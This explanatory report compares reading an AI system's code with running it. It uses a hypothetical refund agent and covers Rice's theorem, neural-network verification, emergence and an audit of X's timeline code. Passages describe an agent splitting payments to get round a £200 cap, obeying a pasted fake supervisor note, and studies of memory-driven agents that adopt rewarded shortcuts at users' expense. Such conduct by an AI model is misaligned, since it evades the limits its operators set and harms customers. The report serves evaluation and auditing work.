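# Code inspection and run-time evaluation of AI systems: what each can show and what each misses

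## What is the difference between inspecting an AI system and running it?

People who need to know how an AI system behaves can read its program code, its settings, its written instructions and the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. They can also run the system and watch what it does. Software engineers have long used both approaches on ordinary programs, where careful reading often reveals much of the behavior because programmers wrote the rules into the code. Reading reveals less about an AI system, because a model's responses come from numbers that nobody chose by hand, and the software around the model may supply it with documents, tools and a memory that change from day to day. Regulators, buyers and outside researchers therefore have to work out how much they can learn by inspecting a system and what they can learn only by running it.

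### A refund agent

An imaginary online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The shop's agent framework, a few hundred lines of code, gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. An outside supplier provides the model. The prompt is one page of standing instructions in English to be courteous, follow shop policy and resolve complaints fully. The agent also has a policy database with the refund rules, a memory with notes on earlier conversations, and a tool that sends money through a payment company. The code blocks any single payment above £200.

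When a customer writes, the code searches the database and the memory for relevant passages and combines them with the prompt and the customer's message into one long text. The model receives that text and produces either a reply or a request to use the payment tool. The code checks a payment request against the £200 limit, forwards it to the payment company and returns the company's answer to the model, which may then act again. At the end, the code writes a note to the memory recording what the customer wanted, what the agent did and what rating the customer gave.

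Each part has a stored side, which this report calls an artefact, and a side that arises only while the agent is running.

| Part | What an inspector can open | What exists only in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Source files and settings, including the £200 limit | The route through the code in one conversation, with its delays and retries |
| Model | The weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model computes), if the supplier allows it | The text that the model produces for one input |
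| Prompt | The page of instructions | The full text that the code assembles around it for one customer |
| Policy database | The refund rules | The passages that a search returns for one question |
| Memory | The notes present on the day of the inspection | The notes that later conversations add |
| Payment tool | Its description and permissions | The payment company's answers |

The customers have no row. Their messages and ratings steer much of what happens, and no file contains them in advance.

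### The two methods

Static inspection means examining a system's artefacts without running it. Code inspection is static inspection of source code, and software tools can do some of it. *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan's guidance on machine learning in autonomous vehicles, defines static analysis as the analysis of source and object code without executing it. Reading the refund agent's prompt or policy rules is also static inspection.

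Run-time evaluation means running the system, in a test or in real use, and judging what it does. Evaluators examine the trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps in one run, including tool calls and their results. Reading conversation logs also counts as run-time evaluation, even though the logs are files, because the reader is judging past runs.

The final outcome alone can mislead. Two versions of the refund agent may both turn down a claim, one because the policy excludes it and the other because the payment tool timed out. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and one by threats. It defines behaviour as patterns of action that arise from the interaction between an agent and its environment. By that definition, the agent's files can contain at most the agent's side of the interaction.

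The word "static" causes some confusion here, because researchers also use it for things other than inspection. Cherep and colleagues call a spam filter or an image classifier a static system, since it maps one input to one output and stops, and they call agents dynamic. An evaluator can read or run either kind of system. The same confusion arises with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A fixed benchmark for the refund agent might consist of 500 stored customer messages, and an interactive one might use a simulated customer who argues back, but both require running the agent. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a model in both a "static" setting, with memory entries the researchers had written by hand, and a "dynamic" one, in which simulated users talked to the agent.

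### Three questions about the same refund

Whether an agent can do X, whether it will do X in a given situation, and how often it does X are separate questions. Let *s* be a situation, meaning everything that reaches the agent in a conversation. Let *p(s)* be the probability that the agent does X in that situation, and *q(s)* the share of real conversations in which the situation occurs. The agent can do X if *p(s)* is above zero for at least one *s*. Whether it will do X in a given situation depends on *p(s)* for that situation. How often it does X is the sum of *q(s)* × *p(s)* over all situations.

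Let X be a single payment above £200. An inspector who finds that every route to the payment tool passes through the limit check can conclude that the agent cannot do X in any conversation, including ones nobody has imagined, provided that the shop runs the code the inspector read. It has been proved that no method can settle such questions for every program, but an inspector can settle them for a check this simple. A tester who saw one payment of £250 would know that the agent can do X, but could not conclude from ten thousand refusals that it can't. Cherep and colleagues take the same caution from research on animals, where failure to detect a capacity does not establish that the animal lacks it.

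Now let X be a refund on a kettle bought 45 days ago, although the shop allows refunds only within 30 days. The code doesn't check the purchase date, because the 30-day rule is a sentence in the database that the model may or may not apply. An inspector can say little more than that the refund is possible and against the shop's rules. A tester can write a message in which the customer makes a sympathetic case for the refund, and send it a hundred times because models usually choose their words partly at random. If seven of the hundred runs end in a refund, the estimate of *p(s)* is 7%.

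To calculate the overall rate, the shop also needs *q(s)*, the frequency of old kettles and sad stories among its customers. No artefact contains that figure, and a test set only approximates it. Even with a perfectly representative test, a clean result does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A thousand conversations without a wrongful refund are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 wrongful refunds in every 100,000 conversations.

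### Where the decisive logic went

In an older refund program, a programmer would have written the rule into the code: if the purchase is less than 30 days old and the item has been returned, pay the refund. Anyone who reads that line knows what the program will do. The corresponding line in the refund agent sends a long text to the model and waits for the reply. If the shop switched to another supplier's model, thousands of decisions might change even though that line could stay the same.

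Khlaaf and Ryan trace the difference to an assumption behind traditional software verification that an analyst can infer what a program does from its design and source code. The design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. What a model has learned is in its weights, and how much of it researchers can read there is a separate question.

This difficulty predates language models. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues argued in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) that people who obtain the code of a large internet platform should not expect to find a line that tests for a user's race and then discriminates. They wrote that once a formula combines many variables, it is virtually impossible to predict its output without putting in specific values, so harmful discrimination may come from an algorithm and its data together rather than from the algorithm alone. Their example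 is the discussion site Reddit, which had published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did, and an important tactic for investigating it was to run the code on data and look at the results.

Code inspection is still useful. Khlaaf and Ryan applied Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial static-analysis tool, to the source code of YOLO, a neural network that recognises objects in images. The tool flagged files that the program opened and never closed, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and many places where the program releases memory without checking that it is allowed to. They warn that faults of this last kind could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. A tester could easily miss this, because the network would still name objects. The refund agent's £200 limit is similarly ordinary code around the model, which a reader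 can check better than a tester can.

### Behaviour that a reader of the files is likely to miss

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole system that no component specifies. In practice, evaluators find it by running or simulating the system. Suppose the shop owes a customer £450. The code caps each payment at £200, the prompt tells the model to resolve complaints fully, and the payment tool accepts several payments per order. The agent pays £200, £200 and £50. The inspector's finding that no single payment exceeds £200 is still correct, but the cap does not limit the total refund as the shop supposed. A double refund caused by a missing check in the retry function would not be emergent, because a reviewer could point to the faulty line. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) treats the first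 kind of problem as the common one, because programmers rarely code misbehaviour explicitly and a regulator is therefore very unlikely to find one offending line.

*Context-dependent behaviour* changes with the instructions, documents, tools or users present at the time. The refund agent might refuse a refund for the 45-day-old kettle, then approve it when the customer pastes in a paragraph that looks like a supervisor's note. If the agent gives different answers to two identical inputs, the cause is the model's random choice of words, not the context.

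*Adaptive behaviour* changes because the system stores or learns something from earlier use. Suppose the agent refunds customers for several parcels that the courier had confirmed as lost, and its notes record "parcel missing, full refund, customer happy" without mentioning the confirmation. Some weeks later, it gives refunds for parcels that customers had signed for. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this pattern overgeneralised experience in *MemEvoBench*, a set of safety tests for agents with memories. The system records a success without the circumstances that justified it, and the same action becomes its default. An agent whose notes never change is not adaptive, although the notes may still influence it badly, as any other document could.

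Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they had received, and gave them to seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record of past success at the expense of the user or the business. This is good evidence that a record of rewarded shortcuts can lead a model to make harmful choices. But because the researchers wrote the histories themselves in this "static" setting, the result doesn't show how quickly a working agent would build up such a record. Testing that requires letting the agent's memory grow as it runs. The researchers report similar results from their "dynamic" setting, which they found harder to run at a scale large enough for statistical comparison.

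*Feedback-driven behaviour* is behaviour shaped by inputs that the system's own earlier outputs have altered. Shao and colleagues describe a service agent much like the shop's, which picks up from its memory that refunds go with good ratings and begins to offer refunds that nobody has requested. They write the process as an update rule:

θᵢ₊₁ = *f*(θᵢ, τᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

Here θ is the agent's changeable parts (model, memory, tools and workflow), τ is the trajectory of one task and *r* is the feedback on it. In the refund agent, only the memory changes. An inspector can read the current θ and *f*, the code that writes the notes, but cannot read future trajectories and ratings, which depend partly on the agent's own behavior. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) attributes what it calls memory misevolution to the same mechanism, in which agents save highly rated trajectories and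 later retrieve the ones closest in meaning to the new task.

Xie and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such ratings. They gave agents memories that already mixed sound and misleading entries, posed three rounds of related questions and stored each answer. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and marked down safe but costly answers. For six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, these biased ratings raised the share of unsafe answers to the question-and-answer tasks in the third round by about 2 to 9 percentage points. The share was already around 80% or 90% without the ratings, so most of the harm in this test came from the contaminated memory the researchers supplied at the start.

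A feedback loop can form without involving the agent's memory. If people post on a forum that the agent pays out for any mention of a scratch, more customers will mention scratches, and the agent will pay out more often even though none of its files have changed. A rush of returns after Christmas also changes the agent's inputs, but this isn't a feedback loop because the agent didn't cause the rush.

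A *latent dependency* is something that the system's behaviour depends on but that is not visible in the inspected artefacts and shows only in operation. For example, the model supplier's serving stack (the hardware, compilers, routing and batching software that turn stored weights into answers) might send requests to a compressed copy of the model at busy hours, and that copy might be worse at counting days. Nothing in the shop's files shows this. Missing a refund limit in a settings file that the inspector had but forgot to open is an oversight, not a latent dependency. Whether a dependency is latent depends on what the inspector has access to. The supplier's engineers could read the routing rules, so the dependency would not be latent for them.

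### Kinds of audit

Outside researchers worked through much of this with search engines and social media before there were refund agents to test. Sandvig and colleagues begin with SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system. Its bias was exposed through use, when travel agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984, after investigations, the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened the rankings to inspection by requiring reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

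Sandvig and colleagues proposed five designs for auditing internet platforms, modelled partly on 1970s field experiments in which US government economists looked for racial discrimination in housing. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) sorted 62 published audits using a slightly different list, which left out user surveys and added the "carrier puppet", a simulated user whose actions affect the real system and possibly other users.

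| Kind of audit | What it would look like for the refund agent | Method | Studies in Bandy's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The shop hands over its source code | Static, unless the auditor also runs the code | 4 |
| User survey | Customers answer questions or share transcripts | Run-time | No category |
| Scraping | A script sends refund queries and saves the replies | Run-time | 30 |
| Simulated users ("sock puppets") | Programs pose as customers with invented order histories | Run-time | 12 |
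| Carrier puppets | Simulated customers whose claims leave notes in the live memory | Run-time | 3 |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruited people use the agent and report what happens | Run-time | 16 |

The counts add up to 65 because three studies combined two methods. Code audits are few mainly because researchers lack access to the code. Most of the systems that interest them are proprietary and, as Bandy notes, offer no code to audit. Such audits are still rare. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 176 auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code directly.

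"Code audit" is a looser term than code inspection. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses it to cover running the code on chosen inputs as well as reading it, and one of the four code audits in Bandy's list is a study of LinkedIn's recruiter search whose main result came from a trial on live queries. When an audit uses both methods, its findings need to be sorted by method, because the method affects what the auditor can claim. Bekavac and Mayer point out that audits that rely on outputs can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why. Access to the code explains a behaviour only if the reason for it is in the code, which is true of the refund agent's £200 limit but not of its leniency about old kettles.

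## What can be established about a program without running it?

The refund agent's £200 limit is easy to check by eye because the code around it is short. Analysis software can do the same kind of check on code that is too long to read, and can cover every possible conversation at once. Programmers have used such software on ordinary programs for decades, and much of it also works on the code around a model.

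The simplest technique is type checking, which confirms that each value is of the right kind. The shop's payment function takes an order number and a sum of money, and a type checker rejects code that could pass it a customer's name instead. Stricter types also set conditions on the value. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a refund amount that must be above zero and no more than the order total. Data-flow analysis traces a value from its source to where the code uses it. In the refund agent, it can show whether the order number in a payment came from the shop's records or was generated by the model, in which case it may not be real.

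Barke and Murali propose comparing the agent's other artefacts as well. For example, a prompt might tell an agent to issue refunds even though none of its tools can check whether the returned item has arrived. An inspector can find that gap before the agent serves any customers. The essay is a research agenda and reports no trials, but it borrows techniques long used in ordinary software.

### Proving that every payment has approval

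Suppose the shop adds an approval check, a function that answers yes only if the warehouse has logged the returned item. In simplified form, the agent's main loop is:

```
approved = no
repeat until the conversation ends:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply requests a payment:
        approved = check(reply.order, reply.amount)
        if approved = yes:
            pay(reply.order, reply.amount)
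        approved = no
```

Nobody can know in advance what the model will reply or what the warehouse log will contain, so an analysis tool works out every value that `approved` could have at each point in the code.

| Point in the code | Possible values of `approved` | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a round | no | The first line sets it |
| After the check | no, yes | The check could give either answer |
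| At the payment | yes | The code gets here only on a yes |
| End of a round | no | The last line resets it |

Each round ends with the same set of values it started with, so the result holds for conversations of any length. The only possible value at the payment is yes, so the agent cannot pay without approval, whatever the model writes. Data-flow analysis completes the proof by showing that nothing changes the order or the amount between the check and the payment.

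This is a small example of abstract interpretation, in which a tool considers more program states than can occur because the larger set is easier to calculate. Let *R* be the states that real runs can reach, *A* the states that the tool considers, and *B* the forbidden states, here a payment while `approved` is no. The analysis is sound if *R* ⊆ *A*, which means it misses no violation. Then if *A* ∩ *B* is empty, *R* ∩ *B* is too, and the tool has proved that no violation can happen. If *A* and *B* overlap, the tool issues a warning, which is a false alarm when the overlap lies entirely outside *R*.

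Correct code can easily trigger a false alarm. Suppose a programmer moves the approval check into an earlier function, which runs only if the customer wants a refund and ends the conversation if approval is denied. A later function makes the payment, also only if the customer wants a refund. No real run can reach the payment without approval. But a tool that tracks `approved` and not whether the customer wants a refund will conclude that `approved` could be yes or no after the earlier function, and will warn about the payment. A more precise tool could track the two facts together and avoid the warning. With *n* such yes-or-no facts, it might have to track 2^*n* combinations, so designers of these tools accept some false alarms to keep the analysis manageable.

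As Barke and Murali point out, such a warning means that the configuration permits a bad run, not that one has occurred. Likewise, an inspector can conclude from the loop that an approved refund may happen, because some reply from the model would lead to one, but not when or how often. The tool allows for any reply, so it gives the same result for a model that never requests a payment as for one that requests a payment in every conversation.

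The proof also assumes that the loop is the only route to the payment company and that the `check` function works. If the agent has a second tool that can run any command on the shop's server, the analysis has to cover that tool too.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can settle such questions for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine even whether a program eventually stops, a question called the halting problem. Suppose a method *H* could do this. A programmer could then write a program *G* that takes the text of any program, uses *H* to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, *G* stops exactly when *H* predicts that it won't, so *H* is wrong about *G*.

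The American logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to almost everything else that a program can do. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, worked with sets of numbers that a program can list, but the usual modern statement is about functions. Let φₑ be the function that program *e* computes, which is undefined for any input on which *e* never stops. Let *C* be a set that contains some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. Then no algorithm can always stop and correctly answer, for every program *e*, whether φₑ belongs to *C*.

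Rice's theorem applies only to non-trivial properties of what a program computes, meaning properties that some programs have and others do not. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

The proof turns any method for deciding such a property into a method for the halting problem, which cannot exist. Let the property be "at some point pays an unapproved refund", and suppose that a method *D* decides it for every program. To find out whether a program *P* stops on an input *x*, write a new program *Q* that works in two steps:

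1. Run *P* on *x* in isolation, so that nothing *P* does can cause a payment.
2. Pay an unapproved refund.

*Q* pays the refund exactly when *P* stops on *x*, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. Given the text of *Q*, *D*'s answer about the refund would therefore also show whether *P* stops, without anyone running *Q*. Since no method can give that answer for every *P* and *x*, *D* cannot exist. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction, with an instruction that harms people in place of the refund. For the general theorem, the second step can be any behaviour that has the property, provided that a program that never stops lacks it. If a program that never stops has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives a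 different, computer-checked proof, which starts from the fact that no general method can tell whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions and needs no program that refers to itself.

Strictly, Rice's theorem is about the function a program computes, while a payment is an action the program takes along the way. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a version of the theorem for visible actions. If a program ever performs a forbidden action, running it for long enough will show this, but no form of checkable evidence can clear every program that never performs the action. For the requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer, evidence cannot in general establish that a program meets it or that it fails, because a customer who is still waiting may or may not get a reply later.

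### From the theorem to AI systems

Several authors draw conclusions about AI from this. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a highly general AI as safe infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a paper on teaching, cites Rice's theorem as showing that guarantees about "aligned" AI systems "can never be total". In its simplest form, the argument is that an AI system is a program, safe behaviour is a non-trivial property of what a program does, and no method can decide such properties, so nobody can verify that the system is safe.

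The conclusion does not follow, because Rice's result concerns methods that must work for every program, and an evaluator usually has one program to judge. Rice remarked, just after explaining his result, that "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The approval proof is one such method. Particular programs can still be very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes a short, readable program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been unable to settle that since the eighteenth century.

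Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that verification of restricted programs could help with a superintelligence, because it would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as its input. But the refund loop could also be written in such a language, and it accepts any text a customer sends. Their argument depends on a stronger assumption, that the system can simulate any program and that its instructions include one that harms people. No general method can tell which inputs to such a system lead to harm, even though the system itself never changes. The refund agent would be in this position if it ran any code that customers pasted into the chat and gave that code direct access to payments. If the pasted code could reach payments only through the approval check, the proof would still hold for all of it, including programs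 that never stop.

The impossibility results also assume that the evaluator needs an exact verdict. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a system when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A shop doesn't need the second requirement, since it loses little if its checker rejects some harmless code. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable list is enough for a gatekeeper if it includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, programmers supply a proof with each program, and the receiving machine only has to check the proof.

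Any sound checker must fail to approve some safe programs. Given the checker, a programmer can write a program that searches for the checker's approval of that same program and opens the safe only if it finds it. A sound checker can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe. The program is about as long as the checker. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar construction against AI systems that act as verifiers, so replacing the checker with a capable model doesn't remove the problem.

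To estimate how often this matters, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test run of 8 steps missed 30.2% of those that did so, and a run of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Runs of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. He concludes that the obstruction comes from programs written to defeat the checker and is rare in ordinary ones. These percentages are weak evidence about agents, because people and models write code for a purpose, not at random. An attacker trying to get a program past a gatekeeper will also look for the rare cases.

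Gumbau Mezquita raises a more serious objection. He grants that an evaluator may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that a general AI would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a proof about today's version will hold for the next. The refund agent changes itself only by adding notes to its memory. The approval proof already covers that, because it allows for every reply the model could give, with any notes. If the agent could also edit its own payment loop, the shop would need a new proof for each version. Gumbau Mezquita is right that restrictions of this sort sacrifice generality, but a shop gives up very little by forbidding its agent to edit that loop.

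The teaching paper's phrase "never be total" is therefore correct about a tool that claims to judge any program it receives, but not about the approval check, whose guarantee covers every conversation as long as its assumptions hold.

### Finite problems that are still too large

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real systems, because they are finite. A language model reads a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the shop can end every conversation after 50 steps, so a tester could in principle try every possible input. But if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long. A tester who had tried a trillion a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30 of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but the tester can't skip those, because nobody has a list of the sensible prompts and an attacker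 can send gibberish.

A gatekeeper can check whether a program limited to *T* steps misbehaves by running it in isolation for *T* steps. Reading the code instead does not reliably save this work. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can compute the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite. He built eight gatekeepers and wrote a program to defeat each one, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that used all its steps was right every time, while the other seven, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time. A quicker check has to leave some programs undecided or make mistakes, which is why sound analysis tools have false alarms.

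For neural networks there is a more specific result. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not:

ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

If an analyst knows which units are passing their totals on and which are giving zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic and easy to analyse. But *n* units have up to 2^*n* such combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a proposed solution (here, an input that violates the property) is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

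Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved properties of 45 real networks. The networks belonged to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and each had 300 ReLU units, which gives about 10^90 combinations. To prove a rule, their program searches for an input that breaks it. It first ignores the ReLU condition and solves the linear part of the problem with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. Then it repairs the units whose values violate that condition. It splits the problem into two cases only when the repairs fail, and most units never need splitting. If the search ends without finding an input, the rule holds for every input in the range. The researchers proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

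The refund agent's model is much harder to verify because language models have billions of weights and use operations that do not break down into linear pieces as ReLUs do. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, but these are still quite different from language models. The method is also limited in what it can prove. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up by the Reluplex researchers, restricts it to properties that an analyst can write as linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Distance and speed can be written this way, but there is no such formula for "a customer tells a moving story about an ineligible kettle", and without one even a much faster computer would not help.

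Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that critical systems often have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot justify that much confidence, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. In a 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby judge such understanding infeasible at present for machine-learning components, and they call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They therefore recommend surrounding the AI with simpler guards that engineers can verify. The shop's approval check is a guard of this kind. It works well because the warehouse log is a plain database entry. If approval depended on whether a photograph showed a cracked kettle, the guard would need its own model, which the shop would also have to find a way to trust. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the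 same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose guards have to recognise other vehicles.

### Behaviour that has to be simulated

The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), calls a property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the facts about the parts and the rules they follow, but only by simulation, which means working through the steps. He calls this form of emergence "innocent" because it needs no mysterious extra ingredient. Bedau's later *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the idea with cellular automata, grids of cells that all change according to one fixed rule.

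The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A reader can learn these rules in a minute and still have no idea what a given pattern will do. One pattern of five live cells, called the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into still shapes, simple repeating ones and a few that drift away. That number isn't apparent from the rules, and people found it by running the game. Patterns in the game can also imitate any computer, so no general method can predict whether a given pattern will ever die out.

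One objection is that some patterns can be predicted without simulating every step. The glider, another arrangement of five cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can say that after 4,000 steps on an empty grid it will be 1,000 cells further along. The glider's movement is therefore not weakly emergent under a strict reading of the definition, although many people would give it as their first example of emergence. One response is to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a prediction needs, which for the glider is four steps.

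Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that a need for simulation is not enough for weak emergence, because a system could also produce a meaningless jumble that nobody could predict. She also requires the large-scale result to be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a list of every detail can capture it. A compressible result may still be hard to predict from the rules, even if the pattern is simple to describe once someone has seen it.

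Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple equations for large-scale quantities in the Game of Life predict its emergent properties well after a researcher has fitted them to simulation data. A model built from the rules for single cells did not predict these properties correctly. In this experiment, finding a shortcut that worked required running the system first.

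An analyst who thinks to ask about the total can tell from the code that the refund agent could split a £450 debt into payments within the £200 cap, because nothing in the loop limits the number of payments. A tool that tracked the running total would warn that it may exceed £200. The possibility of a split payment is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. But the only dependable way known to find out whether the model will split the debt in a given conversation is to calculate its reply from its weights and the full text of the prompt, which is the same as running it. Nobody has proved that trained models have no shortcuts. After watching a few thousand conversations, the shop might well find a simple rule that predicts when its agent splits a payment, but that rule, like Schmickl's equations, would have come from running the system.

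## How much of a deployed system's behaviour is in its source code?

The refund agent's code is short enough that a reader can see where it stops and the supplier's model takes over. Finding that boundary in a large commercial system takes far more work, and outsiders are rarely able to try. Only one of the 176 auditing studies mentioned earlier was a code audit. In it, Weber and Kosterich read the code of 59 open-source news apps, but their audit did not cover a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees.

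Bekavac and Mayer read the code of a large deployed system, the one that fills each user's For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter). X first published parts of this code in March 2023, when its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The September 2025 version that Bekavac and Mayer audited falls well short of that. It shows many of the mechanisms that can affect a post but seldom how strongly they act, and it leaves out the models that do most of the scoring.

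### Walking back from the timeline

The release runs to about 615,000 lines, mostly in the programming languages Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services that call one another. Nobody could usefully read that from the first line to the last. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started from what users see and worked backwards, in five steps:

1. List the components that X describes as live or recently changed, using its help pages and its managers' and engineers' posts. These sources only determine where to look and do not count as evidence about the code.
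2. Start at the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each listed component.
3. Check that the component is reachable, meaning that the pipeline that builds the timeline does call it. Set aside anything that fails this check.
4. Trace each piece of information that the component uses back to whatever produces it, until the trail either ends inside the release or leaves it.
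5. Put the component in one of four classes, and record every point where the trail leaves the release as a dead end.

They used Claude models to find definitions and trace references across files, then verified each claim about the code themselves. The same method would work for the refund agent, starting from the payment and tracing back to what determines it. The four classes also apply to that agent.

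| Class | What the reader has | Example from X | Equivalent in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 | The £200 limit, written into the code |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values used in production | A factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | A limit that the code reads from a settings file the inspector doesn't have |
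| III: interface only | The call to a component and the form of its answer | Labels from Grok, X's large language model | The supplier's model |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts | A list of "trusted customers" that the code mentions and nobody has supplied |

As with latent dependencies, the class depends on the reader's access. A Class II component is Class I for an engineer at X who can look up the production settings. But a dead end is easier to handle than a latent dependency, because an auditor can see from the code that something is missing and ask for it.

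### One reply on its way to the timeline

To show how the classes work in practice, Bekavac and Mayer trace one reply through the pipeline. Its author has the blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription, and the viewer doesn't follow the author. The reply competes with about 1,700 other posts that X gathers when the viewer opens the timeline.

| Step | What the code settles | What it leaves open |
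|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | A service merges posts from about 35 sources outside the viewer's network | Which sources run and how many posts each supplies (II), and how outside search indexes choose them (III) |
| First filters | The reply must be less than 48 hours old, not a duplicate and new to the viewer (I) | Nothing |
| Adding information | The reply gets its author's checkmark status, a score for similarity to the viewer's interests and, if the Grok layer is on, Grok's labels | How the outside services produce these (III) |
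| Ranking | A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the code combines the predictions into a score | The model (III), the ranking weights and the production values of the scaling factors (II) |
| Later filters | Four filters can remove posts that Grok flags as gore, adult content, spam or violent | Whether the filters are on (II) and what earns a flag (III) |
| Assembly | Advertisements and other modules go in at fixed positions (I) | How X picks videos for a carousel whose code is missing (IV) |

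The ranking step matters most, and with the values in the code its formula for this reply is:

score = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅) × 0.75 × 0.75

Each *p* is the predicted probability that the viewer will respond in a certain way, such as liking or replying to the post. Each *w* is a ranking weight that X sets, rather than a weight learned by a model. The first 0.75 applies because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and the second because the post is a reply. Together they reduce the score to 0.5625 times its original value. An ordinary post from an account the viewer follows would keep its full score, so the reply would need a starting score about 1.8 times as high (1 ÷ 0.5625) to match it, other things being equal.

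That statement describes the release precisely but is much weaker as a description of X, because both factors are defaults that the production settings may override.

The ranking weights are even less informative. The release defines 30, all with a default of 0.0. These defaults would give every post a score of zero, so a working ranker must get its values from somewhere else. The permitted ranges reveal a little. The weight for reporting a post cannot rise above zero, so a high predicted chance of a report can never raise a post's score. But 22 of the 30 weights may take any value between −10,000 and 10,000, so for those kinds of engagement a reader can't tell whether a high prediction raises or lowers the score.

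### Real gaps and apparent ones

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the timeline depends on. Three are in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. They include both ranking models in the release, Grok's prompts, the values of the 30 weights, and the process that classes a post as evergreen and so gives it extra routes to viewers. Another is the set of switches that turn whole components on and off. X had announced that it was building Grok into the recommender, but the Grok layer is off by default in the code, and the release doesn't show which setting the company uses.

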